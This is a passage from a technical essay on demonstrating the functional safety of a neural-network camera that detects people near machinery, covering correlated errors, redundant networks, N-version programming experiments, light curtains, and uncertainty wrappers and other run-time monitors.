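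They compare this with the central limit theorem, which fails if one influence dominates. In the simplified example, the camera's misses have one dominant cause, grey clothing beside one cabinet, and the same few technicians create that situation repeatedly. Twelve million entries by 40 workers therefore contain less information than 12 million entries each made by a different person.

### Seasons and habits

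If the developers collect their 12 million entries in a dry summer, the resulting bound applies to dry summers. Spreading the test over a year, with a third of the entries in the rain, gives a valid bound on the yearly average. But the 4 million wet entries, if all are clean, only put the wet-season p below 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, three times the allowance. To show that the camera meets its limit in the wet months, the developers would need 12 million wet entries, which means 36 million over the year.

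People also change their habits in response to the machine. One of the Therac-25's faults appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. According to Schäbe and Braband, operators needed some practice before they could type that fast. The early record came from beginners and became less representative as they improved. Something similar could happen with the camera if workers discover that the machine keeps running when they crouch beside the cabinet. Those in a hurry would then crouch there more often.

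Moving a product to a new environment can immediately have the same effect. Ariane 5 reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket, and engineers reduced their testing because of its good record. On the first flight, in 1996, the new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration crashed the computers of both the main and the backup unit. Schäbe and Braband assume 116 failure-free missions of about an hour each, far too few to demonstrate any SIL. More Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, because none could have produced that acceleration.

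A factory can watch for some changes. If the share of people in grey beside the cabinet rises from one in 10,000 to one in 200, a log of clothing would contain about three such entries in two weeks, up from almost none. But somebody has to know to count grey clothing.

### Retraining restarts the count

Test evidence applies only to the weights that were tested. Schäbe and Braband write that a component with a corrected bug usually counts as a different component. Similarly, Daniels and Tudor argue that 10,000 hours without a failure justify some confidence in a program, but 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten fixes do not, even though neither program has a known defect at the end. They would restart the count after any change, including a change of hardware, unless the developer can justify keeping the old data. Moving the camera's network to a cheaper chip that stores its weights with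 fewer digits therefore counts as a change, even without retraining.

Retraining can alter every weight in a network, whereas a programmer who edits one line of ordinary code can often show which functions the edit affects. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* points out that training can reach a different result even from the same data, which makes parts of an earlier safety assessment hard to reuse. If the manufacturer updates the network every three months, it would need about 2,740 cameras in service to collect 685 machine-years of entries between updates, and each version would finish its test only when the next version was due.

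Recordings can save some of this effort. If the manufacturer stores every entry as raw video with a verified label, it can run a new network on the old entries without waiting for people to walk into the zone again. At ten seconds per entry, 12 million entries are 3.6 billion images, which a computer that handles 1,000 images a second could process in six weeks. This works for the camera because its output hardly affects what people do before the machine stops. It works less well for a driverless car, because the traffic around the car changes as soon as it behaves differently than it did in the recording. Once developers have trained a network on the misses found in a replay, the recordings have become training data, so a second replay without misses proves little.

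The developers can also compare the two networks directly. The new network's p is at most the old network's p plus the probability that the new one misses a person the old one detected. Testers can estimate that probability on fresh video without labels, because they only need to find the entries where the old network detects a person and the new one does not. This may be practical for a small adjustment. But a network retrained to change its answers will differ from the old one on many entries, and someone will have to look at each of them.

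## Errors that occur together

Failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, as hardware engineers assume for two relays in series. Few developers can test 12 million entries, so a developer might try to reach a small probability by multiplying larger ones, either across the many images the camera takes of each person or across two networks that watch the same zone. But a network's errors depend on what the person is wearing and where they crouch, which hardly changes from one image to the next and is the same for both networks, so the errors are not independent.

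### Ten images of the same person

Suppose the network misses people in 1 per cent of images, and a person comes within reach of a moving part if the network misses them for a third of a second, or ten images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But the same 1 per cent could come from one person in a hundred whom the network misses in every image. The probability is then 10⁻², which is 10¹⁸ times higher.

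With real cameras, misses in consecutive images are neither independent nor certain to repeat. Let c be the chance that the network misses a person in the next image, given that it missed them in this one. If that chance doesn't depend on any earlier images, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × c⁹, where 0.01 is the chance of a miss in the first image.

| Chance c that a miss repeats in the next image | Probability of ten misses in a row |
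|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent images) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 (the cause persists) | 10⁻² |

An average value of c can also mislead. Suppose half of the missed images are isolated and the other half show people whom the network never detects. The average c is 0.5, for which the table gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the true probability is 5 × 10⁻³, about 250 times higher.

The rule for stopping the machine also affects the conversion. The camera's code stops the machine only after two "person" outputs in a row, so alternating hits and misses would keep it running. If errors are independent from image to image, requiring two outputs instead of one raises the probability of no stop within ten images from 10⁻²⁰ to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the cause of a miss persists through all ten images, the probability is 10⁻² under either rule.

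Long runs of misses also become more likely the longer a person stays in the zone. A technician who works there for an hour appears in 108,000 images, and at c = 0.5 the expected number of runs of ten or more misses is about one.

The developers therefore have to count entries instead of images. If they record 1,000 people in ten images each and the network misses the person in 100 images, the misses may be scattered and pose no danger, or they may be all the images of ten people whom the network never detected.

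Evidence from ordinary software suggests that no general value of c exists. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made programs fail and ran the programs again on slightly different inputs. The programs failed again between 0 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the fault. The camera's weaknesses could vary as much. An error caused by a reflection on a visor may stop when the wearer turns slightly, while an error caused by grey overalls may persist.

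A model's repeated answers to the same question aren't independent either, even when it draws its output at random. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, three times each on 300 pictures. The models had to follow a path in each picture and report a sequence of colours. Agreement between runs about which pictures the model got right, measured by Cohen's κ, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 per cent of the time. A majority vote over three runs therefore helps less than one would calculate by applying the average error rate to every picture.

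### A second network trained in the same way

Suppose the developers train a second network from new random starting weights and stop the machine if either network reports a person. Each network misses one entry in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one entry in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why this is wrong, in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input x. For the camera, θ(x) is roughly the share of networks that would miss entry x if the developers trained a very large number of them in the same way. Two networks trained separately both miss entry x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the entries that people might make gives

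P(both miss) = E(θ²) = p² + Var(θ)

where p, the average of θ, is the miss rate of a single network. The variance is never negative, so the pair is at best as good as independence would make it, and only if every entry is equally difficult.

Suppose θ, the probability that a network misses a given entry, is 0.1 for 1 per cent of entries and zero for the rest. Each network misses 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ of all entries. Both networks miss 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴ of them, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. This is because the first network misses only difficult entries, and the second misses those with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

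The result depends on how concentrated the difficulty is, even if the miss rate of a single network stays the same.

| Share of entries that are difficult | θ for those entries | One network misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

In the last row, the second network is useless. The same would be true for the camera if every network trained on the developers' pictures missed people in grey beside the cabinet.

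Even a small correlation between two networks' errors can make them fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) writes the joint failure probability of two driving networks as the product of their failure probabilities plus a covariance, which it expresses using the Pearson correlation. If each network misses one entry in 1,000, a correlation of 0.1 gives a joint miss rate of about 10⁻⁴, roughly 100 times the product. The joint rate stays within twice the product only if the correlation is below about 0.001.

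In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues thought nobody could estimate θ for a real project, because it would take many separately developed programs. Training twenty networks costs far less than hiring twenty teams, so the camera's developers could count how many of the twenty miss each recorded entry. The counts would show whether the misses are concentrated on the same entries. They would apply only to that way of training, and twenty networks are too few to distinguish θ = 0.01 from zero.

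### Separately written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, describes the best-known test of independence, which used ordinary programs. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more.

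Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were simple errors in geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and the early analysis found that every common fault occurred in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual faults first and leaves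 the common ones.

They did not conclude that redundancy is useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs, with a majority vote, were on average ten times more reliable than single programs, though some groups were considerably worse than some single programs. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) puts the average gain from pairs of diverse programs at one or two orders of magnitude. If the programs had failed independently, the gain would have been more than three orders of magnitude, because the students' programs failed on about seven tests in 10,000.

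In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, against 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs used the same wrong method for finding the smallest circle around three points. Using different programming languages helped little. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

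Majority voting protects well against one bad program but poorly against mistakes that several programs share. Votes among three programs cut the average from 387 failures per million tests to 131, but much of the gain comes from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, not far above 131. The groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same tests.

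In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) applied Eckhardt and Lee's framework to programs written by 14 language models. Pairs of programs were more reliable than single programs, but the gain depended on the specification, the programming language and the generation settings, so an engineer couldn't apply the gain measured in one project to another.

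### Shared errors in trained models

Trained models show the same pattern. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) compared several image classifiers on photographs of skin lesions. If each image had been equally likely to be misclassified, the number of images that every model got wrong would have been between zero and three. It was 823. The paper suggests that the images are ambiguous or that the models share training data and architecture. The distinction matters to the camera's developers because different training data would help with the second cause, but only a better image would help with the first.

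Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model. A majority vote of 15 independent voters would be right 95 per cent of the time even if each voter were right only 70 per cent of the time. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6 per cent of questions. If their errors had been independent, this figure would have been only 0.003 per cent even if each model had been wrong on half the questions.

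Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models. It also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, as one would expect if improvement removes the scattered mistakes first and leaves those caused by difficult questions. A smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), points in the same direction, but it includes only 12 shared wrong answers and its result is not statistically significant.

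Most of these figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. For the camera, the only dangerous output is "no person", so two networks that both miss somebody always agree. The important figure is how often they miss together. A more suitable measure, from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the example with θ = 0.1, this gives 10⁻⁴ / (1.9 × 10⁻³), or about 5 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent if the errors were independent.

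About 53,000 recorded entries should be enough to show whether the two networks' errors are independent. Of these, about 100 should be missed by at least one network, and about five of those by both. If the errors were independent, even one shared miss would be unlikely.

Proving independence is much harder than refuting it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. The camera's developers have the same difficulty at a less extreme level of reliability. To show that the pair misses no more than one entry in a million, they would need about 3 million clean entries, the same number as if they tested the two networks as a single unit, so they lose the saving they hoped for.

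Errors that several models share also seem to last longer. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) altered 500 images and checked whether models repeated their earlier mistakes. In one of its two domains, models repeated a wrong answer 61 per cent of the time if at least three quarters of the models from other families had given it too, and 27 per cent of the time if at most a quarter had. In the other domain the figures were 19 and 6 per cent. The study didn't control for how confident the models were, and it used altered photographs rather than video. If the pattern holds for the camera, a person whom a second network also misses is more likely to be missed again in the next ten images.

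### Networks that are different on purpose

The developers could try to make the second network fail on different people. Littlewood and Miller analysed this strategy for programs in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If method A has the difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B, then

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. If the entries that are difficult for A tend to be easy for B, the two fail together less often than independence predicts.

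Suppose A is the existing network, for which 1 per cent of entries are difficult, with θ = 0.1. B is a network that uses thermal images, for which another 1 per cent are difficult, also with θ = 0.1, perhaps because thick coats hide body heat. Both networks can miss the same entry only if it is difficult for both. If half of A's difficult entries are also difficult for B, the pair misses 5 × 10⁻⁵ of all entries. If none are, it misses nothing. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 10⁻⁶, which the pair achieves only if no more than one in 100 of A's difficult entries is difficult for B. An engineer who multiplies the rates assumes the overlap is that small, usually without saying so.

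Different difficulty functions can still lead to positively correlated failures. If θ is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B on the same grey-clad technicians, the functions differ but their covariance is positive. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies this model to image classifiers, therefore goes too far in stating that different difficulty functions lead to negatively correlated failures. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment they call rather contrived, where the errors were planted deliberately.

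Measurements on road vehicles suggest that changing the sensor removes some shared difficulties but not others. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared detectors that use cameras with detectors that use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Greater distance reduced the performance of the camera detectors much more. But all the detectors did worse when pedestrians were less visible, and pedestrians who were standing, sitting or lying were harder to detect than moving ones. A technician crouching motionless, half hidden by a cabinet, could therefore be hard for both types to detect.

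The weather can also affect several sensors at once. In the three-sensor example by Werling and colleagues, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian was 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, assuming independence. If all the misses happen in rain, and it rains during a tenth of the encounters, the sensors' miss rates rise from about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000 overall to 1, 2 and 3 per cent in rain. Two or more sensors then miss the pedestrian in about 0.11 per cent of wet encounters, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of all encounters, which is ten times the original figure. Werling and colleagues point out that rain also makes the road slippery, so late detection coincides with longer braking distances. They advise splitting the data by such common causes and estimating a failure probability for each part. This is sound, but somebody has to think of the cause, and each part contains fewer cases.

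Diversity can also make a pair less safe if one network is much less accurate. If B misses half of A's difficult entries because it is a much weaker network, the pair misses 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of entries, five times more than two networks of type A. Littlewood and Miller's work also shows that a majority vote among three versions can perform worse when the versions are built by different methods than when they are all built by one.

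### One error region in every camera

Relays of the same type wear out at different times, but cameras with the same weights have the same error region and make the same mistake when given the same image. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 of these cameras, all of them share that error region.

Clustering changes when misses happen, but not their average number. If each of 1,000 relays fails dangerously at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the fleet has one failure about every 83 days, and the chance of ten on the same day is around 10⁻²⁶. If a machine builder supplies 200 factories with the same grey cabinet, their cameras might together cover 9,600 entries a day. With one entry in 10,000 by someone in grey beside the cabinet, the cameras miss about one person a day. If a workwear company that serves all 200 factories then replaces blue overalls with grey ones, and the share rises to one in 200, the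 cameras miss 48 people a day from the first day.

A software update has the same effect. Suppose the manufacturer sends all 1,000 cameras a retrained network that misses people carrying ladders, who account for 3 in every 10,000 entries. The fleet will miss about 14 of them on the first day. If the manufacturer updates only ten cameras first, it can expect the first miss after about a week and, if somebody notices it, can correct the network before updating the rest. Identical copies also make correction easier, because the same fix can be sent to every camera.

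Copies of an ordinary program do not always fail together. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely coupled copies of the software, and the second copy kept working through 82 per cent of software failures. Many of those failures occurred only in a particular state of memory or timing, which differed between the machines. The camera's network keeps no memory between images, so it lacks this protection. A second camera with the same weights but a different viewing angle receives different images, and its benefit depends on how often it also misses what the first camera misses.

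### Why a relay's β does not transfer

For two networks, the closest equivalent of the relays' β (the share of failures that come from shared causes) is the chance that the second misses a person whom the first has missed. This chance is E(θ²)/p, which was 10 per cent in the example above. An engineer might mistakenly use the 5 per cent assumed for the relays.

For networks, however, the value depends on who enters the zone. Suppose two networks both miss everyone wearing grey beside the cabinet, and each independently misses one in 1,000 of the other entries.

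| | Dry season | Wet season |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entries in grey beside the cabinet | 0.0001 | 0.0050 |
| Miss rate of one network | 0.0011 | 0.0060 |
| Rate at which both miss | 0.0001 | 0.0050 |
| Chance that the second misses if the first does | 9% | 83% |

An engineer who measured a β of 9 per cent in summer and applied it to the wet-season miss rate would expect the pair to miss about 0.00055 of entries, a ninth of the true figure. A relay's β can also change with its surroundings, but the engineer would not expect a change in workers' capes to raise it ninefold.

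*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were most strongly correlated among the most accurate models, so a β measured on two early networks will probably be too low for the more accurate ones that replace them. The usual countermeasures, such as separate enclosures or different maintenance crews, remove some shared causes of failure between two relays. They don't stop two copies of one network from missing the same person when both receive the same image, in which case their β is 1. Werling and colleagues write that, for perception systems, the main difficulty with models of dependent failures is estimating the dependency from failures that are rare.

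### Searching for the error region

The simplest way for developers to look for shared weaknesses before they appear in the factory is to vary test conditions deliberately. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle. They set each of four conditions to low or high: the vehicle's sideways offset, its angle, the speed of the approaching car and the amount of rain. Testers who start with every condition low and raise one at a time, with 20 runs for each of the five settings, use 100 runs and find that offset and speed matter but angle does not. Testers who run all 16 combinations six times each use 96 runs and find that angle also matters, and that its effect depends on speed.

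The data came from a known formula, in which the effect of the angle and its interaction with speed cancel exactly at low speed. The testers who changed one condition at a time varied the angle only at low speed, so they could not see its effect. The camera has the same kind of weakness. It misses neither grey overalls in front of a yellow wall nor orange overalls beside the grey cabinet, so a team that changed one thing at a time would find nothing wrong. The drawback of testing every combination is that the number doubles with each condition, reaching 1,024 for ten conditions.

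Other methods start from images instead of a list of conditions. *VISLIX* (2025) is a tool that finds slices, which are groups of similar images on which a vision model does badly, and describes what the images in each slice have in common. Its explanations for people missed by an object detector include objects blocking the view, bodies only partly in the picture, dim light and unusual viewpoints. Its explanation for one group of false alarms is a similarity in colour or texture between the person and the background. The engineer should treat these explanations as suggestions and stage the conditions to confirm them. The test set also won't show how often these conditions occur in the factory.

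A low-effort way to find misses in unlabelled video is to run a second network on it and review every entry where the two disagree. In the example with θ = 0.1, this would reveal nine out of ten of the first network's misses. It would reveal no misses of people in grey beside the cabinet, because both networks miss them every time and so never disagree. Finding those entries takes an independent record, such as the light curtain's.

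## Adding a conventional safety function or a monitor

If developers cannot show that the camera meets its target, another system can provide some or all of the risk reduction. Braband and Schäbe see only two ways to use AI without an extensive safety assessment. Either a wrong output cannot seriously hurt anybody, in which case the AI needs no SIL, or a simple conventional system with the required SIL checks every dangerous decision and blocks the harmful ones. Only the second option is open here, because a wrong output from the camera can leave somebody within reach of a moving machine.

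### A light curtain that holds the whole SIL

Suppose the machine builder puts a light curtain with its own relay around the danger zone, and the machine stops whenever something interrupts a beam. If the curtain fails dangerously at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and its relay and the brake together at 3 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 4 × 10⁻⁷. That is under the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶, even if the camera misses everybody. If the curtain also meets the standard's rules on architecture and systematic capability, the camera needs no SIL.

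Morikawa and Matsubara call this one of the most popular measures in functional safety. They add that part 2 of IEC 61508 requires the learned component and the conventional one to be sufficiently independent. The engineer has to look for causes that could disable both, and for failures that could spread from one to the other. If the camera and the curtain share a controller, a crash in the camera's software might freeze the controller while the curtain is signalling a stop. Separate wiring removes that problem.

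A light curtain detects a person crossing it, but not a technician who has already walked through and is crouching beside the cabinet. The machine must therefore stay stopped until somebody presses a reset button outside the zone, from a place with a full view of it. If the machine instead restarts when the camera's network finds the zone empty, a technician the network misses is in danger again, and the camera again needs a miss rate of no more than one in four million.

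Distance and speed limits work in a similar way. A person walks at roughly 1.6 metres per second, so if the machine takes half a second to stop, the curtain must stand at least 0.8 metres from the nearest moving part, before any allowance for reach. With a laser scanner that measures distance, the machine can run at full speed only while nothing is within 0.8 metres and slow down as something comes closer. A reviewer can check these limits by hand, which isn't possible with the network's weights.

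Sometimes the conventional layer can provide only part of the protection, for instance because a light curtain's lowest beam is too high to detect people who crawl. The network's share of the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. On its own, the network misses people at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour in dry weather, so the curtain can miss at most one in 400 of those people. In rain, the network's rate rises to 10⁻² per hour, and the curtain can miss at most one in 20,000. The engineer has to measure the curtain's performance on the people the network misses, because both may miss someone crawling in grey.

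### When a simple sensor is not enough

If a conveyor carried 60 pallets an hour through the curtain and each one stopped the machine for 30 seconds, the machine would stand still half the time, and somebody would eventually bypass the curtain. The factory might use the camera to tell pallets from people and suppress the stop for pallets. But if the network mistakes a person for a pallet, or misses a person beside one, the machine keeps running as that person walks in, so the camera is again part of the safety function.

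Other tasks have no simple check. A light beam can detect an obstacle but cannot read a stop sign. Kläs and colleagues observe that a good architecture can make a learned component less critical but can seldom remove it from the safety path completely. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that deep networks for computer vision often have no straightforward substitute.

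### How an uncertainty wrapper works

A run-time monitor leaves the network in place and rejects outputs that are likely to be wrong. For the camera, a rejection stops the machine. The uncertainty wrapper, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE), is one of the more worked-out designs. Kläs and Sembach introduced it in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). The wrapper treats the network as a black box and assesses the conditions in which it is operating.

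It begins with a scope check, which estimates the probability that the network is being used outside its intended conditions. The check can test a fixed boundary, such as whether the GPS position is inside Germany, or measure how closely the current data resemble the development data.

The next step is to sort inputs by quality. The developers list factors that make the task harder, such as darkness, haze, a steamed-up lens or motion blur. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these factors, that groups images with similar error rates. An expert can check the questions because they are readable ("is the lens steamed up?").

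The developers then run the network on representative data that they did not use to build the tree. They count the errors in each group and calculate an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. In service, the wrapper finds the group for the current image, looks up that group's limit and combines it with the chance that the image is out of scope. If the limit is 2 per cent and the chance of being out of scope is 1 per cent, the result is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3 per cent. The system compares this with a threshold and accepts or rejects the output.

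*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tests a majority vote and an uncertainty wrapper on a network that classifies German traffic signs. The network saw up to ten successive images of each sign, with artificial rain, dirt, glare and other defects, and misclassified 7.9 per cent of the images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.6 per cent on average and 3.7 per cent by the tenth image. The wrapper, which estimates the uncertainty of the result, also took into account how far the classifications of earlier images agreed. In 65.9 per cent of cases it gave an upper limit of 0.72 per cent on the probability of error, at 99.9 per cent confidence. Multiplying the uncertainties of successive images, as if the errors were independent, gave estimates that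 were too optimistic almost throughout.

The method clearly separates easy cases from hard ones, but the guarantee is weaker than "99.9 per cent" suggests. The calibration images came from only 392 recorded approaches to a sign, and the team altered each one in 28 ways. A limit calculated by counting the ten images of one sign as separate trials is too low. The team also assumed that every image was in scope and left out the scope check.

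The number of samples in each group limits how low an error bound a wrapper can give. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 samples per group. With no errors in 200 independent samples, the upper limit on the error probability is still 3.4 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.72 per cent takes about 960 error-free samples. At the same confidence, the camera's allowance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ would require nearly 28 million error-free entries in every group that the wrapper accepts.

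The groups also have hard boundaries, so if the tree splits at a brightness of 100 lux, images at 99 and 101 lux can get very different limits although they look the same. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) studied ways to soften these boundaries in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*.

Wrappers have had some practical use. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* reports that the institute and the automotive engineering company IAV fitted one to an existing component. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the German specification of that name, public since January 2024, covers uncertainty in machine learning and uses wrappers as an example. Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification, so the example is not an independent endorsement.

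### What credit a monitor earns

If the network misses a share p of entries and the monitor catches a share c of those misses, a share p(1 − c) remains undetected. The monitor's credit therefore depends on its performance on the entries the network misses, not on average inputs. The table compares three monitors for a case in which a million people enter the zone in dry weather and the network misses 100 of them.

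| Monitor | Entries flagged | Verdicts on the network that are right | Misses caught | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 99.99% | 0 | 100 |
| Flags dim light | 100,000 | 90.0% | 12 | 88 |
| Flags low contrast between person and background | 5,000 | 99.5% | 80 | 20 |

Judged by its verdicts, the useless monitor is the best of the three. The low-contrast monitor earns a credit of 80 per cent, although most of its flags concern people whom the network had already detected. (Those flags cost nothing, because the machine should stop for these people anyway. Flags while the zone is empty do cost production.)

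The credit given to a monitor must also allow for chance. In the stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues, a test on 100,000 images produces about 200 dangerous errors, and the monitor catches 85 of them, or 42.5 per cent. At their confidence level of 99.99 per cent, the lower limit is 30 per cent, which is all they claim.

For the camera, a monitor would have to reduce the miss rate from one entry in 10,000 to one in four million, so it may let through only one miss in 400. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the developers need 1,200 misses, all of them caught. At one miss per 10,000 entries, collecting these takes 12 million entries, as many as testing the camera and monitor as a single unit, so a monitor shortens the proof no more than a second network does. Developers can collect misses faster by asking people in grey to crouch beside the cabinet, but the catch rate then applies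 only to staged misses.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor for almost this task. It compares the internal signals of a person detector with the output of a general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two do not match. They trained it on examples of the detector's successes and failures. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people without the monitor. With the threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The monitor must therefore have caught at least 57 per cent of the misses. With methods that only look for unusual images, the detector found about 65 per cent of the people in the accepted images, hardly better than with no monitor, because it misses many people in ordinary images.

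A 57 per cent catch rate would be a real improvement for the camera, but its miss rate would still be more than 170 times too high.

### Monitors that fail along with the model

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested their monitor on images unlike its training data, with the threshold unchanged. On photographs taken in bad weather, the monitor raised the detector's score only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Averaged over six collections, which also included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the score rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. Rain and fog are a fair test of a safety function, though a factory would rarely need one to detect people in tattoos. The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent for both familiar and novel images, which contradicts its own results.

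Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The first used data from other sensors to check the aircraft's position and attitude against the intended approach. The second checked four properties of the image, such as brightness, against the training data. The third checked for unusual patterns inside the network. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images, under a strict rule that also counted a loosely placed outline as an error.

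| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Inside the network | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in both columns. Only the monitor inside the network did much better than chance, and the three together did slightly better than chance. The network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images that the three accepted. Dario and colleagues concede that such frequent false alarms rule out use in safety-critical systems for now.

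The team then degraded the images. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of them. The monitor inside the network caught about 6 per cent of those errors and rejected 46 per cent of the images that the network got right, because the noise had disturbed the signals it relied on. The image-property monitor rejected every noisy image, which is safe but amounts to switching the system off. Under medium frosted-glass blur, which roughly imitates a dirty lens, the same monitor rejected 19 per cent of images and caught only 16 per cent of the errors.

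The same thing can happen to the camera without any damage to the image. Suppose most technicians in grey visit the cabinet on the morning round in summer, when low sun through a window washes out part of the picture. A wrapper learns to reject images with glare and so catches 80 per cent of the misses. When the rain comes, people in grey capes visit the cabinet all day and there is no glare, so the wrapper no longer catches the misses.

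| | Dry season | Wet season |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by the network, per entry | 0.0001 | 0.0050 |
| Share of misses that coincide with glare | 80% | 0% |
| Misses left after the wrapper | 0.00002 | 0.0050 |

The network's miss rate rises fiftyfold and the whole system's rises 250-fold, but the wrapper still outputs the summer limit for images without glare. To prevent this, the developers would have to recalibrate in the rain, which they would do only if someone suspected that rain affected the miss rate.

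### Keeping the camera out of its error region

The developers already know that the network fails on grey beside grey, so they could exclude that situation from the conditions of use. This would not improve the network, and somebody would have to keep the situation from arising. If the operating manual forbids grey clothing in the hall and 99 in 100 workers comply, the wet-season miss rate falls from 0.0050 to 0.00005 per entry, which is still 200 times the allowance. An automatic gate that recognises grey capes would have to let through no more than one in 20,000, the same figure as for the curtain, and would itself need a safety assessment.

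Painting the cabinet yellow works better because nobody has to remember anything. It needs only a rule against repainting the cabinet or parking a grey crate in front of it.

Simple measurements help when a machine enforces an operating limit. Dario and colleagues point out that monitors of the operating domain mostly apply fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify. But a monitor cannot enforce a limit that no sensor measures. Their own operating domain required clear daylight, but their monitor could not check for it because the data had no weather information. Only 64 per cent of the training images in the public dataset they used fell inside the domain.

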